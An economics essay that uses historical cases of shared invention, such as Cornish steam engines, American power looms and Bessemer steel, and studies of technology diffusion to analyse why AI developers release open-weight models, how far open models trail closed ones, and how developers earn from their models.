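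Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. In 1811 Cornish mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly publication that gave the duty, design and operating methods of engines across the county. The average duty rose from roughly 20 million in the early years to about 60 million by the mid-1840s.

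Cornish engineers also largely stopped patenting their inventions. Bessen and Nuvolari's *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* reports that Cornish engineers took out 12 of the 128 British steam-engine patents up to 1812, but only 9 of the next 1,007. Mine owners disliked patents too. Most waited to install Arthur Woolf's more efficient engine until his patent on it expired in 1818. Woolf did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

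The sharp contrast with Watt's years doesn't show that the patent alone held back efficiency. Many mines let their engines deteriorate after Boulton & Watt's staff left, and the gains began only in the 1810s. The *Reporter* and Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engine arrived within about a year of each other, so it is hard to separate the effect of publishing from the effect of a better design. But efficiency kept improving for three decades, which suggests that engineers were learning from the published results.

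### When sharing costs nothing

Bessen and Nuvolari argue that while a new technology competes with an old one, an inventor can tell competitors about an improvement without losing the profit from it. Economists usually assume that the inventor would lose the profit, because competitors would produce more and drive down the price.

Suppose old machines make cloth for $8 a unit in running costs plus $2 for the machine itself, so cloth sells for $10. New machines also cost $2 a unit, but their running costs are only $3. Buyers want 100 units at $10, and ten more for each dollar off the price. The model also assumes that owners of old machines cannot cheaply convert them, and that something limits how much the new machines can produce, such as a shortage of people who can run them.

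| Most that new machines can make | Price | Profit per unit on new machines | What happens to old machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | $9 | $4 | All keep running, but don't earn back their full cost |
| 60 units | $8 | $3 | Some stop |
| 130 units | $7 | $2 | All stop |
| 150 units or more | $5 | Nothing | All stop |

In the first row, the new machines could belong to two firms that make five units each. If one firm finds a way to cut its running cost by another dollar and tells the other, neither can make more cloth, so the price stays at $9. The inventor earns $5 a unit whether it shares or not. It could charge for the improvement instead, but if the two split the other firm's gain evenly, the fee would be 50 cents on five units, or $2.50. Negotiating might cost more than that, and the inventor may want to hear about the other firm's next idea.

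Secrecy is worth much more in the last row. A firm that keeps the improvement to itself can make $1 on every unit it sells, or $150 if it supplies the whole market. If it shares, competition brings the price down to $4 and nobody earns anything extra. The limit on production explains the difference. At 130 units, the old machines have already stopped, but sharing still costs the inventor nothing.

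### Looms, rails and copper

American power looms fit the model well. William Gilmour, a mechanic from Scotland, had one running in Rhode Island by 1817. He didn't patent it, and sold the drawings to a fellow mechanic for $10. Francis Cabot Lowell's company at Waltham did patent its loom, but earned only $8,354 from licences between 1817 and 1823. It paid its shareholders $718,000 over the same period. A licence brought in a one-time payment of $15, whereas a loom weaving the company's own cloth made over $200 a year.

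After 1821 Paul Moody, the company's mechanic, stopped patenting, and his later inventions spread quickly to other mills. But skilled mechanics were scarcer than designs, and from 1823 the company's machine shop worked almost entirely for closely related firms.

Weaving a yard of coarse cloth took about 40 minutes on a handloom and 8 minutes on a power loom in 1835. By 1833 power looms had replaced handlooms and British imports in the American market for coarse cloth. The number of loom patents jumped at about that time, and inventors patented every significant loom invention of the next two decades.

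American steelmakers shared knowledge within a club. From 1866, a group of patent owners licensed the Bessemer process, which makes steel quickly by blowing air through molten iron. For $5,000 plus about $5 a ton, a mill received plans and could send two people to train at a plant in Troy, New York. It also had to open its own plant to the group. Between 1867 and 1877, the price difference between a ton of steel rail and a ton of pig iron fell from $122 to $27.

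In 1877 American Bessemer steel made up more than half of all rails for the first time, and the mills formed a new patent pool that admitted no newcomers. The pool closed slightly earlier than the model predicts, since iron rails were still cheaper and had much of the market. The owners may have acted on their expectations of the market. Their remaining patents did not keep out many competitors, and the industry later turned to mergers.

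Cornwall's copper mines support only half of the argument. A mine owner lost little by helping a neighbour, who could dig up only the copper on his own site. But cheaper deposits abroad undercut the mines before the new engines reached the stage at which sharing should stop. Cornwall's share of the world's copper fell from about two thirds in the 1820s to a tenth in the 1860s. Sharing didn't guarantee profits. The Dolcoath mine reported on its engines most often and paid out £20 for each pound invested, while Cook's Kitchen, which also reported often, paid out only £0.16.

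Bessen and Nuvolari chose three episodes in which people were known to have shared, so their cases don't show how often inventors in the same position chose not to share. Watt, for example, enforced his patent strictly even though his engine competed for decades with the older Newcomen engine, which burned far more coal. This was probably because his income came from fees for the engine, whereas the mine owners' income came from copper.

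### What developers gain by giving weights away

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in Watt's position, because they mainly sell access to their models. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, expressed their view in 2025: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." The software-industry analyst firm RedMonk quotes the remark in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* and concludes that open weights are a tactic, because they don't make a business on their own.

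Several companies that use this tactic make their money from other products and services. Nvidia sells chips, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba hopes that people who build on Qwen will rent its computers. Economists call goods that people use together complements. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink, so an ink company wants printers to be as cheap as possible.

By the same logic, a company can release a model to weaken a competitor. A company that needs AI for its main business, as Meta does for its social networks, would rather not depend on a competitor's model. Giving away a good model of its own also limits what the competitor can charge.

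In *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the political argument that concentrating control over very capable AI in a few institutions would be dangerous. This argument applies most strongly to the best models, whose weights Meta has not released. But Zuckerberg also counts free access through Meta's own products as a way of spreading AI, and Meta can provide that without releasing weights.

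Companies that are behind have more to gain from openness. A developer whose model isn't the best will struggle to sell it at a high price, so it gives up little by releasing the weights and may gain users. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta's return to open models in August may have been an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

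Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot have no advertising or chip business to support them. Webster (2026) suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek showed them how an open release can attract investors and staff. The start-ups also have too few chips to serve all their users while training the next model. State money helps too. RedMonk mentions an $8 billion national AI fund and says China helps subsidise companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI.

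The chip shortage makes these start-ups resemble the firms in Bessen and Nuvolari's model. American closed models set a high price, and RedMonk puts the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about half that of Claude Opus 4.8. If Moonshot cannot serve more customers, it loses little when someone else serves them.

However, the model assumes that sharing doesn't let competitors produce more. A cotton mill that received Gilmour's drawings still had to find mechanics, but a cloud company with spare chips can download Kimi and start selling access to it almost at once. If enough companies do this, the price will fall to little more than the cost of running Kimi, and Moonshot will have nothing left for research.

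Recent licences address this problem. Lambert notes in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), that the licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once revenue passes $20 million. Everyone else can still use the weights for free. The terms target the companies most able to take the developer's customers, though few courts have tested such licences.

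### Who released and who held back in 2026

| Company | Weights released | What it kept back or restricted | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder, a more advanced model | October |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Large sellers of access need an agreement for K3 | November |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-Max in two sizes | The larger has commercial restrictions | September |
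| Nvidia | Nemotron models | Part of the training data | October |

Meta has changed course most often. It released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but never released those of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break with Llama. In August Meta promised to release the weights of version 1.2 of Muse Spark.

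By the time Meta released open weights, as Muse Spark Open, it had newer models. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta said that Muse Wonder, its closed model of October, matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

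Muse Spark Open was behind Meta's best model but ahead of every other American open model, so it was a bigger step for American users than its place in Meta's range suggests. According to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, without it and a model from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

Alibaba initially kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed, but then released a version with 27 billion parameters under a standard open-source licence and one with 2.4 trillion under stricter terms. Moonshot made its licence more restrictive between Kimi K2 and K3, but then published the full weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

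Companies can also limit sharing by delaying the release of weights. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have often taken 100 days or more. During the delay, the developer is the only seller of the model, much like the holder of a very short patent.

### Beijing wants openness and control

On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended the speech by warning about losing control of AI. The phrase "open source and openness" also appeared in a Chinese plan from 2017, before anyone was releasing large language models.

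Open models benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world and undercutting the American companies that Washington is trying to keep ahead. They may also create goodwill. The risk is that nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it, even if someone uses it against China. The government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 but did not, so officials presumably considered the risk acceptable.

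Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Chinese authorities to restrict open-weight releases. The best models need expensive hardware, and anyone using one to reach large numbers of Chinese people would have to do so on closely monitored platforms. Webster finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

Policy analysts warned in July that new rules might be close (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). October's draft export controls, which cover new open-source releases, partly confirmed their warning. Yet in November the Communist Party's newspaper celebrated Kimi K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open-source model (People's Daily, 2026, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*). Beijing seems to be acquiring the means to block a release while still encouraging companies to publish their models.

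### Do followers stop sharing when they catch up?

Bessen and Nuvolari's model implies that a company that earns its money by selling access to its AI models will stop publishing the best ones when free copies start to cost it a lot of revenue. A follower probably reaches that point when it catches up with the leading developers, because customers would then pay a high price for its model and cheap copies would draw them away.

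The history of AI research broadly fits this pattern. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, when hardly anyone was paying for such models, and the leading American companies became more secretive as the market grew. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 after a nine-month delay, but kept GPT-3 closed. In 2025 it released an open model, gpt-oss, while selling access to better models.

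Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed also fits the prediction, since it came just as the company said it had caught up. But Meta had kept Muse Spark closed in April, when it was behind, so its competitive position can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot's stricter licence for a stronger model is weak support for the prediction. No Chinese developer has yet overtaken the best closed models, so the prediction hasn't been tested in the case that matters most.

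A follower might also close its models because they had become too expensive to train and give away, because a government forbade their release, or because the developer thought a model was too dangerous. The timing can help distinguish these reasons. If Moonshot stopped publishing while it was still well behind, rising costs would be a better explanation than success. If Beijing refused a licence, that would not be evidence of what Moonshot wanted.

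The prediction would be wrong if Moonshot or Z.AI built a model clearly better than every closed one, published the weights within weeks on terms that let competitors sell access cheaply, and then did the same with its next model. One such release could be a bid for attention, but a second would be hard to explain that way. The same behaviour by Nvidia would be much weaker evidence, because Nvidia would still profit from selling chips.

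### Rebuilding software and rebuilding models

Open-source software is the best reason to doubt that sharing must end once a technology succeeds. The Linux operating system overtook its proprietary rivals on servers long ago, and competing companies still contribute to it. Most of them sell something else, such as hardware or cloud services, so they have little reason to stop. The Linux licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide the source code.

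Linux contributors can rebuild all of Linux from what is published, so they don't depend on any one company. When the company behind the database Redis adopted a more restrictive licence in March 2024, former contributors took the last open version and continued it as a new project, Valkey, within about a week. They could do this because they had the source code, and turning it into a working program cost almost nothing.

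Users of an open-weight model could keep and adapt the last weights released, but they could not repeat the original training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A few groups publish everything, including the American institute Ai2 and a public consortium in Switzerland. Even then, anyone rebuilding a large model would have to pay for the computing again.

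Improvements to open-weight models are also harder to combine than improvements to open-source software. A Linux maintainer can accept one programmer's repair and another's new feature into the same version. If one team adapts Qwen for law and another adapts it for medicine, the result is two different sets of weights, and there is no equally dependable way to merge them. Alibaba may learn from both teams' work, but it will produce the next Qwen in its own training run.

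Collective invention in AI therefore happens more through papers than through weights. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on the one DeepSeek had published for its V3 model, much as a Cornish engineer could start from the best engine in the previous month's *Reporter*. A developer could stop releasing weights and still take part in this exchange of designs, just as the Cornish mine owners shared how their engines worked without giving away their copper.

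## How long a technical lead lasts

A company with the best technology loses its lead in stages. First a rival builds something as good, then anyone can obtain an equivalent, and eventually most of the people who could benefit are using it productively. These stages can be far apart. Meta's Muse Spark, launched 118 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of model ability. But Meta didn't release weights for any model in the Muse Spark family until October 2026, ten months after GPT-5.2 came out.

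Comparisons between AI and older technologies often mix up different kinds of delay. The figure of more than a century for steamships measures the time until distant countries were using them. It shouldn't be compared with the four-month figure for AI, which measures only the time until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

### How soon rivals learned and copied

The economist Edwin Mansfield timed the spread of new industrial techniques in several ways and got very different answers. He collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and they learned within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail.

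A competitor that knows how a product works still needs time and money to bring its own version to market. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, an imitator needed about 70% of the time the innovator had taken and 65% of the money. But for about a seventh of the products, copying cost at least as much as the original work, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed. Competitors still imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

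The lead these figures imply depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose a product takes 36 months to develop and 25 months to copy. A rival that hears about the project after 15 months and starts at once will launch 4 months after the innovator, while one that starts a year after the launch will be 37 months behind. Frontier AI is closer to the first case, because the leading developers work on similar problems at the same time and can try a competitor's model on the day it comes out.

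Adoption took longer still. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms to begin using an important new technique. These were large companies in the same country and industry as the first user, so most of them must have known about it.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure diffusion and found that the most common lag before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are much longer than Mansfield's one year, partly because a citation appears only after someone has learned of an idea, used it and published the result.

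### How long technologies took to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption dates from later growth. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly. After they allow for income and general trends, the logarithm of use rises in proportion to:

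ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since adoption. The slope of this curve is one divided by the number of years since adoption. A country that adopted a technology 10 years ago gains from this source five times as fast as one that adopted it 50 years ago. Economists can infer the adoption date from how quickly growth is slowing.

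Comin and Hobijn dated the invention of steam and motor merchant ships to an American steamboat patent of 1788, and estimated that the ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These are the dates that best fit the curves, and a steamship could have docked in Lagos long before 1959. Comin and Hobijn also discarded nearly a third of their estimates as implausible because those estimates put adoption more than ten years before the invention. The trend over time is clearer than any single date. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

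Shorter lags did not make countries equal. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates the date a technology arrived from how intensively people used it afterwards, using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Average lags ranged from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 years for the internet. The table shows what the paper's trend lines imply for technologies from three years, with Japan counted as "Western".

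| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1920 | 17 years | 27 years | 33% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The gap in when technologies arrived almost disappeared, but the gap in how intensively countries used them grew. Low incomes alone do not explain the growing gap in use, because the measure already allows for poorer countries buying less of everything. Individual countries and technologies vary widely around the trend. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why intensity of use diverged. In their model, differences in the timing and intensity of use account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century, and low intensity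 of use mattered most in the twentieth.

A later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, added newer digital and energy technologies. It reports that the average lag is 41 years and that use in developing economies is 53% of the level in advanced ones.

### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

Most estimates of how long an AI lead lasts measure the capability gap, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers usually calculate how long ago the best closed model performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. *World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, uses a similar method to compare countries, calculating how many years earlier Americans had used a technology as intensively as people in another country did. But it measures use, while the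 AI estimates measure test scores.

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6, which was above GPT-5 but below Gemini. Based on these three models alone, Kimi was 153 days behind, or about five months, counting from Gemini's release.

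The scores have wide margins of error, and the estimated gap depends heavily on how researchers treat those margins. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If by this rule Kimi had also caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but not with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, the gap would be only 74 days.

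The gap also grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. A month after its release, Kimi K2.6 would have been 183 days behind by the simple calculation. Epoch AI therefore averages the gap over every day in a period. The average from January to May 2026 was four months, but it would have been six if open-weight models had needed a strictly higher score to count as having caught up.

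Other estimates use different tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for cybersecurity and for a test on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

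| Estimate | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, averaged from January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, averaged from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
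| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | 93 days |

Raschka's 93-day figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an American company that won't use Chinese models faces a gap almost twice as long.

According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that the best closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could complete tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could. If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can do one of about 7 hours. A customer whose longest task takes three hours may not notice the difference. Interconnects argues that the price of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it, but that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

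### Why the estimates differ

The tests exclude unreleased models. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the open-weight model is seven months behind the company but only four months behind what customers can buy. The published gap is therefore a reasonable guide for a business choosing a model, but it probably understates how far ahead the frontier developers are and how long they have to prepare defences before others have the same capability.

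The choice of benchmark can matter even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, estimates that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind closed models at its release in December 2024, because it only matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. On Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, DeepSeek V3 scored 132.3, well ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 126.8 but behind OpenAI's o1-preview at 134.6. Since o1-preview came out in September 2024, these scores imply a gap of three and a half months.

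Benchmarks also go out of date, because a test can no longer show which models are ahead once nearly all of them get nearly every question right. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and looks at the benchmarks that mattered in each.

Developers can also tailor a model to a public benchmark by training it on very similar questions or by picking the version that scores best. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open-weight model did. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret.

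Training to the test probably explains part of that difference, but perhaps not all. All the reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were private, so open-weight models might just be weaker at reasoning. Testers also often run open-weight models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and some providers run the models badly. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores. Still, businesses mostly give models work that is not in any public benchmark, so the longer gap may be closer to their experience.

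The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is shrinking. The same 17-benchmark comparison found that it had grown since January 2025, but the Artificial Analysis index shows open-weight models getting much closer after December 2024. In June, Dborin (2026) extended that trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and projected that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. Raschka's figure of 93 days is the gap on that date. Dborin had already cast doubt on the projection by noting that the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

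One could make a similar forecast from Mozilla's data. The length of task that open-weight models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models, so open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on this forecast, because a single strong release on either side can change the trend.

### Free weights and uneven use

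Anyone with an internet connection can download a new open-weight model on the day of its release, but use of generative AI is still uneven. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had grown by almost a percentage point since the first half of the year, when the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%, though the ratio hardly changed. Building the best models does not guarantee wide use either. The estimate was 28% for the United States and 64% for the United Arab Emirates.

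Those figures count occasional and heavy users alike. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 comes closer to measuring intensity, since it divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The index covers only one American company's service, which many Nigerians cannot afford, so it probably exaggerates the inequality in AI use as a whole. Microsoft found that DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions.

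So far this resembles Comin and Mestieri's finding that recent technologies arrived almost everywhere quickly, but poorer countries used them much less. But their data covered decades, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Countries that are behind now may simply be a few years late.

AI use also varies widely among companies within a single market, even though they can all download the same model weights. According to Eurostat, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. Across the EU, it was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones.

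### What slows use down

Computing power is one constraint on the spread of AI capabilities. Even at half a byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which alone would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. Most companies would rent access from a provider that owns such chips, but those with confidential records or a poor connection may be unable to. American chip controls make access to computing power even harder in some countries.

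Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. A clinic that needs to run a model on its own computer may therefore wait about a year for a given ability, while a company that rents a large open-weight model waits a few months.

Skills are harder to buy than chips. Mansfield found that firms and countries that spent more on research tended to adopt other people's technology sooner. Besides producing inventions, research therefore gives a company people who can judge an outside invention and adapt it, which is a large part of absorptive capacity. A bank with its own engineers can test three open-weight models on its own documents and find out which one gives made-up answers, while a bank without them has to trust a salesman or a public benchmark. In Eurostat's surveys, EU firms that have considered AI but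 not adopted it most often cite a lack of expertise as the reason.

Reorganising work is often the slowest part of adopting a technology. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how this held back electricity in American factories. A steam engine drove every machine in a building through long rotating shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build cheaper factories on a single floor, but they had good reason to wait while their old buildings still worked. Public power stations opened in 1882, yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and did not supply half until about 1920.

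Suppose an insurance company takes ten days to settle a claim, and reading and summarising the documents takes one of them. An AI model that does this instantly shortens the process by only 10%. To save more time, the company has to decide which claims the model may approve, connect it to old databases and establish who is responsible for its mistakes. Freely available model weights help little with any of this. If the model accounts for a tenth of a project's cost, a free one saves at most a tenth, and less once the company has paid for chips to run it.

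AI may still spread through workplaces faster than electric motors did. A company can try a model without replacing its building, and the model can write much of the software that connects it to the company's records. Staff can also learn from it, as new workers did from the customer-support assistant. These advantages mostly reduce the need for skills, and do less to change who has to approve a claim or who is liable if it is wrong.

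Mansfield found that firms that were slow to start using a technique tended to replace their old methods faster once they had started, and that the same was true of countries. Late starters can copy arrangements that others have already tested and skip the first, worst versions of a technology. A Romanian manufacturer that starts using AI in 2027 may therefore need less time to reorganise than a Danish one that started in 2023, provided it has someone who can do the work.

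## Who earns from AI when capabilities spread

An inventor often earns less from an invention than competitors, suppliers or customers do. In 1973 the British company EMI, best known for its records, brought the CAT scanner to the United States. The scanner used X-rays to make cross-sectional pictures of the body. General Electric began taking orders for a competing scanner in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979. That same year, the collapse of EMI's scanner business forced the company into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries, which later sold the scanner business to General Electric.

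Teece explains in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that EMI didn't offer the training and service hospitals needed to run such a complicated machine. General Electric and another American company, Technicare, already provided both, and hospitals knew and trusted them. EMI was slow to see that this mattered. Its competitors could take a scanner apart and copy the main features, but EMI couldn't build a service network as quickly. EMI was also unlucky, because new American rules in 1977 made hospitals get approval for expensive equipment, which shrank the market just as competition arrived.

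A service network is a complementary asset, something a company needs besides the invention to earn money from it. Some of these assets are generic. Many factories can make running shoes, for instance, so a factory owner can't demand much of the profit from a new design. Others are specialised and scarce. Teece argues that when competitors can easily copy an invention, most of the profit goes to whoever controls the scarce assets. If the invention is hard to copy, its inventor has time to build those assets or can sell licences. Teece chose examples whose outcomes he already knew, so they illustrate how inventors lose the profit but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

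### What the average innovator keeps

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators at first capture about 7% of the benefit, and that their share then shrinks by about a fifth each year as competitors catch up, while society continues to benefit.

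Nordhaus used profit and productivity figures for American business as a whole, so 2.2% is an average over industries as different as drugs and retailing. It also depends on his judgement of how fast profits fade. A share this small can still cover a developer's costs. If an AI model costs $3 billion and creates $200 billion of value, the developer gets $4.4 billion and makes a profit. If it creates $100 billion, the developer gets $2.2 billion and loses $800 million. A developer that foresaw this loss would not build the model, and society would miss a net gain of $97 billion.

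### Large fixed costs and close competitors

The cost of training a model is the same whether ten people use it or a hundred million. A $3 billion training cost comes to $10 each for 300 million subscribers but $100 each for 30 million, so the largest seller can charge the least. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) adds that one model can check code, plan holidays and edit text, which spreads the cost over many industries as well as many customers. Both effects favour a market with a few very large developers.

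Yet competition was fierce when they wrote. Their first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The cost of training protects established developers mainly from companies that cannot raise billions.

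Competition between nearly identical products can push prices down to the cost of running them. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each spends $2 on computing to produce a million words. If one charges $10, the other can take all its customers by charging $9, and the undercutting stops only near $2. At that price, neither recovers any of the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra reported that many observers thought the leading developers' prices in 2024 barely covered their running costs. Developers cannot keep charging so little without outside money, so they need either a lead over their competitors or a complementary asset that their competitors lack.

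### How long a lead has to last

An invented example shows how the length of the lead affects profits. A model costs $3 billion to develop and sells for 12 months before a successor replaces it. After running costs, it earns $500 million a month until a competitor matches it, and $100 million a month after that. If the lead lasts L months, total earnings in millions of dollars are:

500L + 100(12 − L) = 1,200 + 400L

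The developer breaks even when this equals 3,000, which requires a lead of 4.5 months. It loses $600 million with a three-month lead and makes $200 million with a five-month lead.

| Change to the example | Lead needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months |
| The model costs $4 billion | 7 months |
| It earns nothing once a competitor matches it | 6 months |
| It earns $200 million a month once a competitor matches it | 2 months |
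| A successor replaces it after 9 months | 5.25 months |
| The model costs $7.2 billion | None is long enough |

In the last row, the cost grows 2.4 times in a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates training costs have grown, while earnings stay the same. Even a full year without competition would bring in only $6 billion.

On most broad tests, open-weight models have been three to five months behind, which is close to the break-even point in the example. But the example's numbers are invented, and a closed competitor can also end a lead. A closed competitor probably does less damage because it has its own training costs to recover, whereas any company with chips can sell access to an open-weight model.

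Complementary assets affect how much a developer earns after its lead ends. Customers may stay because the developer's model is built into their software, because they trust its security or because it offers good support. In the example, keeping an extra $100 million a month reduces the lead the developer needs from 4.5 months to two. General Electric could enter the market three years after EMI because it had such assets, while EMI had only its lead.

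### One developer's accounts

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports figures from the frontier developer's November 2026 securities filing. Quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which has little to do with whether its models earn more than they cost.

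These figures combine the earnings of successive models, so they can't be used to work out how much of a lead Anthropic needs. A growing developer collects revenue from its current model while paying for a more expensive one. Suppose it spent $1 billion last year on a model that earns $2 billion this year, and it is now spending $3 billion on the successor. It reports a loss of $1 billion this year, although the first model made a profit of $1 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in a 2025 interview. The argument is sound as long as the successor also pays for itself.

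Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are spread over several years, and revenue has been growing very fast, though its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. If growth stopped, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers. Much of what customers pay for Claude will therefore go to the owners of chips and data centres, as one would expect from Teece's argument.

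### What customers pay, and whom

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two 2025 papers that found open-weight models to be 70% to 90% cheaper than closed models of the same ability. OpenRouter's data fit this finding. Closed models account for 80% of the text there but 96% of the revenue, which implies that customers paid six times as much per word for closed models as for open ones.

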